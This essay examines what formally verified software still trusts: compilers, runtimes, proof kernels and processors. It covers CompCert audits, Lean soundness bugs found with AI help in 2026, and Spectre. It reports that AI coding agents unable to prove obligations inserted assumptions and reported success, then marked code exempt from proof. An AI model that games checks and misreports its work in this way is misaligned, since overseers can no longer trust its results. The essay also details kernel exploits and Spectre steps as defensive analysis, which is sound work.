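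Every verified configuration relies on the assumptions about boot code and hardware. None covers start-up, the debugging interfaces or the unit that, on some machines, confines devices to their own areas of memory. The side-channel assumption matters only for the Sabre Lite and the HiFive, the only configurations with a confidentiality proof.

A customer could easily miss these differences. seL4's *Supported platforms*, a board-by-board list from July 2026, labels a platform "verified" when all its proofs are complete, "including functional correctness, integrity and information flow". The definition doesn't mention the machine code.

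It is harder to establish how well the assumptions have held in practice, because most of the evidence comes from the developers. seL4's developers report that nobody has found a functional defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use since 2009. They did find small defects in every class of unverified code in the verified configurations, including boot code, and in their assumptions about hardware and the compiler, but they don't say how many. A functional defect here means a departure from the specification, so a badly chosen specification wouldn't count. Still, the developers run hundreds of tests on every code change, and the same people wrote the verified and unverified code to the same standard, so the difference in defects is good evidence that the proof helped prevent them.

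### Random tests of C compilers

An outside group had already tested verified code much more aggressively. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and three colleagues at the University of Utah published *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, a study based on their program Csmith, which generates random C programs. These programs avoid everything the C standard leaves undefined, so each has one correct result. Each program prints a checksum of its variables when it finishes. The testers compile it with several compilers, run the results and compare the checksums. If two differ, at least one compiler has compiled the program incorrectly.

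Yang's group reported 325 previously unknown defects in 11 compilers, according to Sewell and colleagues' summary of the study. Five were in CompCert, all in the unverified front end, which reads the program text and prepares it for the verified part. After using about six years of processor time to look for wrong-code errors in the version of CompCert then under development, the group called it "the only compiler we have tested for which Csmith cannot find wrong-code errors", in a passage that seL4's developers quote.

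Besides the defects in its front end, early versions of CompCert had one at the other end of the compiler, where the proof also stops. On PowerPC processors, they could produce an instruction with an address offset too large for its format. The assembler, which turns the compiler's textual output into machine code, rejected such instructions, so users got an error message rather than a faulty program.

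### An audit of CompCert

If CompCert successfully compiles a program that does nothing the C standard leaves undefined, its theorem guarantees that the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source. The developers wrote most of the compiler in Coq's own language, which a tool translates into OCaml, an ordinary programming language, and they wrote other parts directly in OCaml. The proof ends at a data structure that lists the compiled program's instructions. Handwritten OCaml code then replaces compound instructions, such as "copy this block of memory", with real machine instructions and prints the program as text for an ordinary assembler.

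*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines the places in this chain where an error could make the output wrong, both in CompCert's official releases and in two variants. Most of the bugs it describes were in the last few steps.

Some defects were mistakes in the printing code, which needs a separate case for each instruction. A fused multiply-add takes three numbers and computes *a* × *b* + *c*, but CompCert printed the arguments of some of these instructions in the wrong order. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4 the right answer is 10, but swapping the first and last, for instance, gives 14. In another case, CompCert printed "and" instead of "nand", which inverts every bit of the result. The assembler accepted these lines because they were valid instructions. The errors went unnoticed because programs seldom use the affected instructions, and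 the "nand" error was found only by testing with randomly generated programs.

CompCert expands its memory-copy instruction differently depending on the size of the block, the alignment of the data in memory and whether two of the registers involved are the same. On four processor families, the expansion code checked the registers incorrectly, and CompCert produced faulty programs without warning.

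A third problem concerned registers, the small stores inside the processor. Compound instructions often use some of them as scratch space, overwriting their contents. A file in the verified part declares which registers each instruction overwrites, and the handwritten code has to match it. On three processor families, some declarations left out registers that the code did use. This seems to have produced no faulty programs, because CompCert never kept lasting data in those registers. However, some compilers save time by leaving a function's return address in its register if the function calls no others. A programmer could have added this optimisation to CompCert for two of the families and proved it correct in Coq, yet the compiled program would have lost its return address and jumped to the wrong place.

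*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, reports a division of the trusted base into formal models of components, components that have no model, and the tools that check the proof. The printing code had no model, so its mistakes affected only the instructions it printed. The register declarations were part of a model, where an error is worse in one respect because later proofs can build on it and still pass.

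Monniaux and Boulmé found no problems in the verified parts or in the step that produces OCaml code from Coq, although academics have put much effort into removing that step from the trusted base. They recommend more ordinary measures, such as systematically testing every instruction the compiler can print. They also suggest splitting the compound instructions into simpler ones, so that the complicated choices are in verified code and the unverified code only carries them out.

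Something close to that has now happened for memory copies. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how Framatome uses CompCert to compile software that shuts down nuclear reactors. Engineers draw diagrams, a generator turns them into C, and a separate program checks the C against the diagrams before CompCert compiles it. The generated code copies many small structures, and CompCert handled those copies slowly, using the same unverified code that had contained the earlier bugs.

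In a version called Chamois-CompCert, a proved step breaks each copy into pieces that correspond directly to hardware instructions. The remaining unverified code only translates these pieces one by one. In a test on 82 controllers, the new compiler made the affected functions 1.64 times faster on average, and sorting the variables in the generated code raised that to 1.90. A smaller trusted base rarely comes with faster code, but it did here, partly because nobody had dared to optimise the unverified version. Framatome still had practical and administrative work to do before it could add the change to its product.

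### Three verified distributed systems

Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues carried out the best-known search of this kind outside compilers, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, research systems in which several machines cooperate over a network, each with a machine-checked proof. By reading the code and testing it, they found 16 bugs:

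| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, files and operating system | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

The study found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. Some crashed servers or gave clients wrong answers, which the proofs were supposed to prevent. The researchers then built tests for the boundaries of the verified code, and these automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs. This suggests that the original developers could have caught most of the bugs with little effort by testing the parts they hadn't proved.

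### A heap overflow beneath a verified program

In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan tried a more automated search. Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, and ten AI agents had used it to write and verify lean-zip, a program that compresses and decompresses files. One of its main theorems covers any input smaller than 1,024³ bytes (one gigabyte):

decompress(compress(*data*)) = *data*

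Gopinathan (2026) tested lean-zip with an AI agent, Claude, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that nothing would reveal that the code was verified. Claude set up 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software a stream of altered inputs and watch for crashes. It also wrote 48 malicious files by hand and used tools that detect illegal memory access. The fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours. They found no memory error in the verified code, but they found one heap overflow in Lean's runtime and one way to crash lean-zip with a malicious archive.

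The overflow comes from the way processors add. A 64-bit number can hold values from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1, and when a sum is too large, the processor drops the part that doesn't fit. To create an array of *n* bytes, the Lean runtime asks for 24 + *n* bytes of memory, because each array begins with 24 bytes of bookkeeping. If *n* is the largest possible value, the sum becomes

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23

and the processor keeps only 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes, which isn't even enough for the bookkeeping. The function that called it still believes that it has room for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes and copies the file into memory that belongs to something else. The 24 largest values of *n* all wrap around in this way.

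A ZIP file of 156 bytes can trigger the fault, because whoever makes the file can set the recorded size of its contents to the maximum. The fault was in every version of Lean 4 up to then, so it could affect any Lean program that lets an outsider choose the size of a read. A fix was awaiting approval when Gopinathan wrote his account.

The crash has a simpler cause. The agents had proved nothing about the part of lean-zip that reads archive headers. This part tries to allocate as much memory as the header specifies, without comparing that number with the size of the file, so a header that specifies several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and stop.

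The result for the verified code is impressive, but the tools did little to test the theorem, which is about getting the original data back. They looked for crashes and illegal memory access, most of which Lean's own rules prevent even in programs without any theorems. A program that quietly returned the wrong bytes would have passed most of these checks. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip compressed itself, whereas the fuzzers spent much of their time on damaged or malicious ones. The search and the proof therefore support each other less than they seem to, though each covers some of what the other leaves out.

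### Security software written by AI and checked by a prover

Tobias Philipp, of the German company secunet, had AI coding agents write and verify a much larger body of software. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes 77,700 lines in SPARK, a form of the language Ada designed for proofs, covering encryption, secure network protocols and a messaging program. A tool called GNATprove breaks the task into proof obligations, small statements that must all hold, and passes them to SMT solvers. It proved all 49,280 of them. (About 5,000 belong to a component that a human wrote.)

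Most of these proofs establish less than the total suggests. For a few components, such as the hash functions and the AES cipher, GNATprove proved that the code computes the right function. For the network protocols and the new encryption schemes meant to withstand quantum computers, it proved only that the code has no run-time errors, such as overflows and reads outside an array, and code without such errors can still compute the wrong result.

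In one case it did. SSH, the usual protocol for remote logins, derives each encryption key by hashing four values joined together: a shared secret *K*, a hash *H* of the opening exchange, a letter *X* that identifies the key, and a session number. The agent swapped two of them:

standard: hash(*K* ‖ *H* ‖ *X* ‖ *session*)

agent's version: hash(*K* ‖ *X* ‖ *H* ‖ *session*)

Every proof obligation passed. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, the most common SSH program, also appeared to work, since that stage depends only on *H*. The first encrypted packet then failed because the two sides had computed different keys. If Philipp had tested the agent's program only against a second copy of itself, both copies would have made the same swap and communicated without error.

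The other case concerned FrodoKEM, one of the quantum-resistant schemes. The agent's code always packed two bits into each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The code passed every proof and matched the official test values for the smallest version. Only the test values for the larger versions exposed the error.

A stronger specification would have turned both defects into failed proof obligations. Philipp writes that proof could not have reached either one, but that is true only of the proofs he had, and he suggests that standards bodies should publish machine-readable specifications. These defects got through because nobody had stated the relevant property, whereas the Lean overflow got through because the proof relied on something false. Engineers can correct the first kind of error by writing more theorems about the same code, but no further theorem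 about lean-zip would have revealed a fault in the runtime.

The agents also bypassed the proof check. In an early project, an agent that couldn't prove some obligations inserted statements that made GNATprove assume them, then reported success. After Philipp forbade this, agents began to mark code as exempt from proof. He couldn't ban that outright, because code that handles network connections needs the exemption, so he relies on human review to catch misuse. Agents writing verified programs have an incentive to add assumptions to the proof in this way.

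Philipp's own list of what must be trusted includes the compiler, which has no proof, the source of random numbers, the timing of the code, and the tests, which the agents also wrote and nobody audited separately. FrodoKEM took only about six hours of human supervision, while a junior developer's comparable version took about six weeks. Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative only. If later projects save as much time, there will soon be much more verified software, and machines will write more of its specifications.

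### How far the pattern goes

In all these searches the defects lay outside the proved properties, and many were close to where verified code meets a file, a network or a processor. This is partly true by definition, since any defect that remains after a sound proof must come from the proof's assumptions or its specification. The result is still informative, because a proof checker could have accepted a false proof, or the specifications could have been so weak that the proved code was as unreliable as any other. Csmith tested whole compilers from source text to running program, regardless of what anyone had proved, and CompCert still did far better than its competitors.

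The searches provide much less evidence about how often the remaining layers fail. Nobody has drawn a random sample of verified systems, and the few that people have searched are mostly research projects whose authors published everything. Search effort has also varied enormously. The lean-zip fuzzers used less than two weeks of processor time, assuming one core each, compared with six years for CompCert.

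The 105.8 million lean-zip runs produced no memory errors, but their inputs weren't a random sample of what users supply. A fuzzer builds new inputs by altering old ones, so they resemble each other and don't resemble ordinary files. If the sample had been random, the result would imply, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one user input in 35 million causes a memory error (3 divided by the number of runs).

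The lists of assumptions have a different weakness. They contain only what somebody noticed, in whatever detail they noticed it. seL4's entry for assembly code points to 340 lines that a reviewer can read in a day or two. Every user of Lean assumes that the runtime is correct, which also covers the wrapped addition but doesn't show a reviewer where to look. CompCert's register declarations were very detailed, but some of them were wrong for years.

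## Soundness bugs in proof checkers

The machine-checked proofs described so far all depend on the program that checks them. Isabelle, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) each have a proof kernel that makes the final decision. A proof kernel is the purest case of a small checker because it controls no devices and its specification is a logic that people can study on paper. In 2026, AI systems nevertheless found ways to make several kernels accept a proof of False.

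### Why only the kernel has to be right

In the 1970s Robin Milner and his colleagues built a proof assistant called LCF. They wrote it in ML, a programming language that let them define a data type called "theorem" and allow only one small module to create theorems. The rest of the program could store theorems and pass them around, but it could get a new one only by calling the module's functions, each of which carried out one rule of logic. For example, one function takes the theorems "if *A* then *B*" and "*A*" and returns the theorem "*B*", or an error if the two don't fit together. A badly written program that searches for proofs can therefore waste time, but it can't produce a false theorem unless a rule is wrong or ML lets other code bypass the module. Isabelle still follows this design, which is called the LCF approach.

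Under the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, a proof assistant must also write out each finished proof in full, so that a small separate program can check it. The files can become very large, which LCF-style systems avoid by discarding the steps once they have the theorem. But a complete proof lets a sceptic check the result on another machine, with a checker that somebody else wrote in another language. Lean and Rocq keep complete proofs.

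In both designs the kernel has to satisfy one condition. For every proof *p* and statement *s*,

kernel accepts *p* as a proof of *s* ⇒ *s* follows from the axioms

The converse matters much less, because a kernel that rejects a valid proof is only a nuisance. If the condition fails even once for *s* = False, a user can prove every statement and its negation. Existing proofs that don't rely on the flaw are still valid, and rechecking them with a repaired kernel confirms this.

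HOL Light, which follows the LCF approach, has a kernel of ten basic rules in a few hundred lines of code, while Lean's official kernel takes several thousand lines of C++. Lean's kernel is larger partly because a proof in Lean is an expression whose type is the statement being proved. To check a proof, the kernel has to work out types and decide whether two expressions are equal by definition, as 2 + 2 and 4 are.

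The kernel also handles inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to build their members. For instance, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. The kernel uses this declaration to generate a recursor, the rule that permits induction over the type. A faulty recursor in effect adds a false rule to the logic.

### The search in March

In March 2026 Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with tips from experts, to search for proofs of False in several kernels. The model found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda (Chris Bailey's Lean kernel, written in Rust), one in lean4lean (Mario Carneiro's Lean kernel, written in Lean), and none in Lean's official kernel.

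The March search missed at least one serious flaw in the official kernel, although its result had looked encouraging. The flaw came to light in July, and the security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) lists every version of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0 as affected. Anderson's "tiger teams" had the same limitation, since failing to break into a system could never establish that it was secure.

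*Lean4Lean* (2024) gives a reason why soundness bugs are hard to find. Ordinary tests mostly help with frequent, minor faults, but soundness bugs are rare and tend to occur where the developer never thought of the error condition, and so never wrote a test for it. Expert tips about where to look may have the same weakness, since experts suggest places they have thought of.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

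The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Nobody has proved it, but on 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it.

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explained the bug in a postmortem quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The fault in the official kernel involved inductive types with parameters, such as "list of *T*", where *T* can be any type. A parameter is a phantom if none of the ways of building a member of the type mentions it. An inductive type can also be nested, as when each node of a tree contains a list of smaller trees. To process a nested type, the kernel replaces the inner part with an auxiliary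 type that it generates. This replacement dropped phantom parameters, so the kernel never checked the expressions supplied for them. Someone who put a malformed expression there could derive False.

This couldn't happen in ordinary use, because Lean's front end, which reads what people type, checks the same position and rejects the malformed expression. The exploit needs a metaprogram, a program that runs inside Lean, to send the declaration straight to the kernel.

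Nanoda did check the parameter, but it had an unrelated bug. It didn't verify the record type named in a projection, which is an expression that extracts one field from a record. The proof's author, human or machine, had put a projection with the wrong type name in the position that the official kernel skipped. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug separately, and Bailey's project had fixed it a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so the current nanoda rejected the proof.

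When two checkers both have bugs, it is normally best if the bugs are unrelated, because an accidental error is unlikely to trigger both. But a deliberate attacker can combine them in one proof. Kumar thinks the timing was coincidental, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested instead that models strong enough to find such bugs had only just become available.

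Kiran Gopinathan, who had tested lean-zip in April, reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later. Version 4.32.2 came out the same day. In its release notes (2026), the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, promised to invest in hardening, testing and more independent kernels.

Brossard objected that the Lean project had neither a security policy nor a private channel for reporting vulnerabilities. He added that if a company had used Lean proofs as evidence to certify a product, someone would have to recheck them all with a repaired kernel. Security databases have since begun to list flaws of this kind as vulnerabilities. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026) describes a related flaw that an attacker could exploit by getting someone to build a project or import a malicious package.

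### More flaws in the kernel's rules

A week before the Collatz report, Patrick Hulin found another soundness bug with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's notes for version 4.32.1, the bug came from a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel. The kernel failed to reject definitions of a certain kind that contained a free variable, which is an undefined name.

On 10 August, version 4.33.0 fixed three more soundness bugs and one suspected case, according to Lean's notes. They affected the kernel's names for its auxiliary types, its treatment of levels, and the module system, which controls which parts of a file are visible to other files. Every type in Lean has a level, and the lowest is for propositions, the statements that one can prove. The kernel had failed to recognise some level expressions that could turn out to mean "proposition".

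Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three further routes to a proof of False. Lean's notes for version 4.33.1, released on 21 August, describe the fixes. One of the three routes relied on an order-dependent cache. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions that it had already found equal. If it had found *a* = *b* and then *b* = *c*, it put all three in one group and from then on treated *a* and *c* as equal.

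That is sound reasoning about equality, but the kernel's own test is incomplete, so it sometimes fails to recognise equal expressions. A direct test of whether *a* = *c* could fail, but the same test could succeed after the other two. Neither result was dangerous alone, but the change between them was, because the kernel works out a recursor's type in one pass and its computation rule in another. An attacker could make the test succeed in one pass and fail in the other, so that the type and the rule disagreed, and derive False from the mismatch. The developers replaced the groups with a plain list of the pairs tested, so earlier tests no longer affect the result.

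OpenAI's agent then built two different exploits from this bug. *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, a page on the Lean Kernel Arena, which runs many Lean checkers on a common set of tests, records that official kernels from version 4.28.0 to 4.33.0 accepted a proof of this kind. These kernels also rebuilt the same broken recursor when they rechecked the proof from an exported file, so a second check with them would not have caught the error. Most kernels that construct the recursor in their own way rejected the declaration as malformed.

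Selsam's models also found a missing guard on projections. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so the kernel must reject projections that extract data from a proof. Otherwise, a user could extract 0 from one proof and 1 from another proof of the same proposition, then derive the contradiction 0 = 1.

Before allowing a projection, the kernel tested whether the relevant type was a proposition. If it couldn't determine this, it treated the type as not a proposition instead of rejecting the expression, and so skipped the guard. Nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof. The fix took two attempts because another file contained its own copy of the old test.

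### A counter in the runtime

Selsam's third finding concerned Lean's runtime, not its logic. For each object in memory, the runtime keeps a counter of the references to it. When the count falls to zero, the runtime frees the memory for reuse. The counter has 32 bits, so it can take only about 4.3 billion values. If a program creates enough references to one object, the counter overflows and no longer matches the actual number of references.

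The runtime can then free an object that the kernel is still using, and the kernel keeps reading that memory even though it may now contain something else. According to Lean's notes for version 4.34.0, released on 14 September, an attacker could use this to prove False on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, which many laptops have. The developers changed the runtime to freeze a counter before it overflows. The runtime then never frees the object, which wastes some memory but does not affect soundness.

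Checking every rule in the kernel against Lean's logic would not have revealed the bug. Neither would a formal proof about those rules, unless it also covered how the runtime stores the kernel's data. Like the heap overflow beneath lean-zip, the bug came from a number too large for the space allotted to it, in code that every Lean program depends on. Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda, were not vulnerable.

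An unchecked case in the kernel's own code can also corrupt memory. The Arena has a test for an earlier flaw of this kind, described on its *always-decline* page. One function in the official kernel did not check whether replacing a name with its definition had succeeded. If the name had the wrong number of level parameters, the replacement failed and the kernel corrupted its own memory.

### Borrowed arithmetic and compiled code

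Lean's kernel uses an outside library called GMP to calculate with large whole numbers. The kernel could derive 123,456 × 789 step by step from the definition of multiplication, but this would be too slow, so it uses the library's answer instead. If GMP returned a wrong product, the kernel would accept a false equation, and a contradiction could follow.

Since version 4.33.1, Lean has required version 6.3.0 or newer of the arithmetic library GMP, because older GMP versions contain bugs that can make Lean accept false results in corner cases. The official portable Linux releases had used GMP 6.1.2, which came with an old collection of packages that the developers had chosen for compatibility. The kernel now also refuses to compute numbers larger than 128 MB, roughly 300 million decimal digits, to stay within the range where people have used GMP heavily. The 4.33.1 notes don't mention anyone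 proving False through GMP, so this was a precaution against known defects. But GMP had been part of the trusted base of every Lean proof that used it, whether or not the proof's author knew.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), published in September by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a flaw the company found outside the kernel, in a Lean function that extracts part of a string. Lean has a logical definition of this function, which the kernel uses for proofs, and a separate compiled version that runs fast. Given a request for one byte at a position extremely far past the end of the string, the logical definition returned the empty string and the compiled version returned the whole string. An AI model, GPT-5.6, helped find the disagreement during a code review experiment.

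The difference affected proofs because Lean has an option that lets a proof run compiled code and accept its answer as true, which is convenient for long calculations. Without that option, it would only have been a bug in Lean programs. The Trail of Bits team used the option to prove that the same piece of text was both empty and not empty, and then "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem. About three hours after the report, the developers merged a fix for the memory fault involved, and they corrected the difference within five days.

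Lean's command for listing a theorem's axioms shows when a proof depends on compiled code. It showed an extra entry for the false proof of Fermat's theorem, so a careful reader would have noticed that the compiler was part of the proof's trusted base. The list has no entry for the runtime or for GMP, because Lean treats them as part of the checker. This made the flaw in the reference counter more serious, even though it was harder to exploit.

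### Comparator and the independent kernels

Checking the list of axioms a proof uses is the simplest defence, but the false disproof of Collatz passed that check. Users who receive proofs from strangers need something stronger. In May 2025, Rute (2025) described to other Lean users a tool that would be safe to use for AI-generated proofs, proofs submitted for prizes, and huge libraries. He wanted Lean's developers to treat any approval of a proof that didn't match the statement as they would a kernel bug.

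Lean's developers now recommend a tool called comparator. It works roughly as follows:

1. The person who wants the result writes the statement in a file of their own.
2. Comparator compiles the submitted proof in a sandbox, which limits what any program hidden in the proof can do, and exports the result as plain data.
3. It compares the theorem in the exported data with the trusted statement and checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
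4. The kernel, running in a separate process, checks the exported proof again. The user can have nanoda check it as well.

The comparison in step 3 matters because a submission could prove a different theorem with the same name. Separate processes matter because a metaprogram that runs in the same process as the kernel can interfere with it, which Lean's developers have long regarded as unsafe. Lean's leaderboard for AI-written proofs already uses comparator. It accepts any solution that is correct and passes comparator, and does not require the proof to be readable.

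The release notes and the Arena's test page show which of these measures would have stopped each confirmed soundness bug in the official system between July and September:

| Flaw | Fixed in 2026 | Stopped by a separate process? | Stopped by nanoda? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free variable in a definition | 22 July | Yes | Not needed |
| Unchecked phantom parameter | 28 July | No | Only by an up-to-date version |
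| Module system | 10 August | Yes | Not needed |
| Name clash in nested types | 10 August | Yes | Not needed |
| Misjudged level expression | 10 August | No | Yes |
| Order-dependent cache | 21 August | No | Yes |
| Missing guard on projections | 21 August | No | No |
| Overflowing reference count | 21 August | Not stated | Yes |

A separate process would have stopped three of the eight bugs. Adding nanoda would have stopped four more, if the user kept it up to date. Neither would have stopped the eighth, a missing guard on projections. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean did not have that bug. But lean4lean did have the phantom-parameter bug, because its treatment of inductive types closely follows the official code, and the Arena's page *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it is "not really an independent implementation". A port copies many of the original's mistakes, which makes it less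 useful as a second check than a kernel whose authors made different ones.

In February 2026, Breitner (2026) counted five checkers on the Lean Kernel Arena, three of them serious and complete. By late November the Arena had 36 entries, though some are variants of others. People have written checkers in Haskell, Python, COBOL, Fortran, assembly language and the typesetting system TeX. The Arena tests each checker on valid proofs, invalid proofs and some corner cases where either answer is acceptable. It ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept and then by how many valid ones they reject, which is the right order for a soundness test.

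The official kernel, by then at version 4.35.0, rejected all 97 invalid proofs and accepted all 150 valid ones. Nanoda also rejected every invalid proof but declined to judge two valid ones. Nine of the 36 entries accepted at least one invalid proof, and six of those nine accepted the same one, which involves nested inductive types. Some of the six share code, but programmers who write a checker from scratch also seem to have trouble with nested inductive types.

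A perfect score is weak evidence that a kernel has no unknown flaws. Several of the invalid proofs are in the suite because someone has already exploited a bug with a similar proof, and kernel developers can download most of the tests and fix their code until it passes. This protects users against the return of old bugs, but it would not have revealed the phantom parameter in June, when nobody had thought to test it.

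### Proofs from strangers and from machines

All three of Selsam's findings require deliberately constructed input and, according to Lean's notes for version 4.34.0, don't matter to people who only check code they have written themselves. The same is true of most of the other flaws. A mathematician who types a proof into Lean is very unlikely to refer to one object billions of times or to bypass the front end with a malformed declaration. For such users, the kernel's record is still excellent, and the bugs of 2026 give them almost no reason to doubt their theorems.

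The situation is different when the proof comes from someone who benefits if the kernel accepts it, such as a person claiming a prize. An AI system rewarded for every accepted proof is in much the same position, whether or not anyone intended it to cheat. When Philipp's coding agents couldn't prove something, they told the prover to assume it. A more capable agent might find it easier to exploit the kernel than to prove a hard theorem. Selsam's results suggest that this is now within reach, since an AI agent turned a single reported bug into two working exploits. In a comment that Brossard quotes, de Moura wrote that "this is going to keep happening" because AI systems are so good at exploiting such bugs.

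The proofs are also becoming too long for people to read. Anthropic reports that Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean uses 29,511 theorems, all of which its team rechecked. Trail of Bits puts the proof at 13 million lines. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean FRO said it had run the code through Lean's checker and had "full confidence" in the proof, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

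With a traditional proof, experts read the argument and would probably object if it used a contradiction hidden on page 300. Here the kernel's acceptance of the proof is almost the only evidence. Several kernels can all accept a false proof, although the Hindustan Times finds their existence reassuring because a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. That expectation is reasonable for accidents, but the projection bug was in both of the kernels that careful users would have run, and the false Collatz disproof got past two kernels that had no bug in common. There is no sign that either of the new proofs exploits a flaw, but anyone relying on them should recheck them with several current kernels, and do so again after each new soundness bug.

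### Is the kernel too large?

De Moura called the Collatz bug a mistake in the implementation, not a flaw in Lean's logic. He pointed out that checking with an independent kernel still works, because fooling both kernels took two distinct bugs. On this view, the response in the summer of 2026 was the right one because each attack left the system a little stronger. Outsiders attacked the kernel in public, the developers fixed each bug within hours or days, and more people wrote their own checkers.

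Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, thinks too much sits in the kernel. In systems of the HOL family, which includes HOL Light, the kernel has no built-in notion of inductive types. A program outside the kernel constructs each one from the basic rules. If a bug in that program makes a construction invalid, the kernel rejects it, so the bug can't produce a false theorem.

The location of the bugs gives considerable support to Paulson's view. The phantom parameter and the name clash were both in the code for nested inductive types, and the attack on the cache worked by producing a broken recursor. The cache and GMP were there for speed, which a kernel could in principle leave to other programs. The seven proofs of False in Rocq also fit his view, because Rocq's kernel handles inductive types too. But this evidence is weaker than it looks without an equally determined search of a much smaller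 kernel for comparison.

Lean can't easily move these features out of the kernel, because its logic builds almost everything on inductive types. Removing these types from the kernel would mean redesigning the system and its libraries. Speed also matters, because fewer people would recheck a proof of 17 million lines if the kernel were slower. The Arena measured the official kernel taking 34 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

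Lean's developers have moved in Paulson's direction without changing the logic. The kernel used to generate recursors and install them unchecked. Since version 4.33.1, it has checked each recursor's type and confirmed that its computation rules produce results of that type. As long as this simpler check is correct, the complicated code that generates recursors can contain a mistake like the one behind the cache exploit without endangering the logic.

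The reference counter overflow is a harder case for Paulson, because even a 300-line kernel needs a compiler, memory management and a processor. If such a kernel had run on Lean's runtime, the overflow could have affected it too. A second kernel in another language protects against that kind of fault, but much less well against a misunderstanding that two programmers share. A smaller kernel helps with shared misunderstandings because it has fewer rules to misunderstand.

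## Processor attacks that break correct software

Even a correct proof kernel on a correct runtime depends on the processor. Proofs about machine code, such as seL4's on ARM, model the processor by its instruction set, the documented list of instructions and what each one does to the registers and memory. Real processors also do things that the instruction set leaves out. Since 2018, researchers have used these behaviors to steal secrets from correct programs. Other laboratory attacks alter a program's data or change what the processor's instructions do.

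### What the instruction set leaves out

Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, treats an instruction set as a function that takes the contents of the registers and memory and returns their contents after one instruction. A chip contains much more than this. It has caches, which hold copies of recently used data, and predictors, which guess where the program will go next. The chip implements its instruction set correctly if, each time it completes an instruction,

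registers and memory in the chip = registers and memory according to the instruction set

This condition doesn't restrict how many clock cycles an instruction takes or what it leaves in the cache. Reineke gives the example of a simple processor that takes 32 cycles to divide, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. It computes every quotient correctly, but anyone who can time a division by a secret number learns whether that number is 0 or 1. Caches also leak information through timing. A read takes a few cycles if the data is in the cache and can take hundreds if it has to come from main memory, so a program's timing depends on what the processor has read recently.

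Designers keep these details out of the instruction set so that they can build faster chips that still run old programs. Reineke points out that this also lets them introduce a new leak without violating their own documentation.

### A correct test that leaks a secret

Modern processors use speculative execution. When a program reaches a test whose result isn't available yet, the processor predicts the result, runs ahead on that basis, and discards the work if the prediction was wrong. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, showed how to exploit this with two lines of ordinary code:

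```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 256];
```

An outsider chooses *x*. The first line makes sure that *x* is a valid position in array1, so that nobody can use the second line to read other memory. The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker calls the code several times with valid values of *x*, until the processor predicts that the test will succeed.
2. The attacker then removes array1_size from the cache and supplies an *x* far outside the array, chosen so that array1[*x*] is a secret byte *k* elsewhere in the program's memory.
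3. To perform the test, the processor has to fetch array1_size from main memory. While it waits, it runs the second line speculatively. It reads *k*, then reads array2 at position *k* × 256, which puts that part of array2 in the cache.
4. When array1_size arrives, the test fails. The processor discards its results and restores the registers, but the cache keeps what it has loaded.
5. The attacker times a read of array2 at position *n* × 256 for every *n* from 0 to 255. The one fast read reveals *k*.

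If the secret byte is the letter K, which computers store as 75, the fast read is at position 75 × 256 = 19,200. Multiplying by 256 spaces the positions so that each falls in a different part of the cache. A demonstration program read about 10,000 bytes per second this way on a 2014-era Intel tablet. Kocher and colleagues confirmed the flaw on processors from Intel and AMD and on ARM-based phone chips. They also wrote a JavaScript version that could read the memory of the browser process it ran in.

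A proof that this code never reads outside array1 would still be valid despite the attack. *Spectre is here to stay* (2019) makes the same point about a similar program, where a test guards the read and no execution should go out of bounds. The processor also meets its correctness condition, since it never completes the forbidden read. The secret leaks through the cache and the clock, which are missing from the proof's model, so rechecking the proof would not help. The attack affects a confidentiality theorem, such as seL4's, more directly, because the theorem is meant to rule out leaks but covers only those its model can represent.

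### How Meltdown differs

Researchers disclosed Meltdown at the same time as Spectre. In Meltdown, the attacker's own program tries to read memory that belongs to the operating system. The processor's documented protection forbids this, and the attempt causes a fault. But on the affected Intel processors, the instructions after the read could use the value before the fault took effect and leave a trace of it in the cache.

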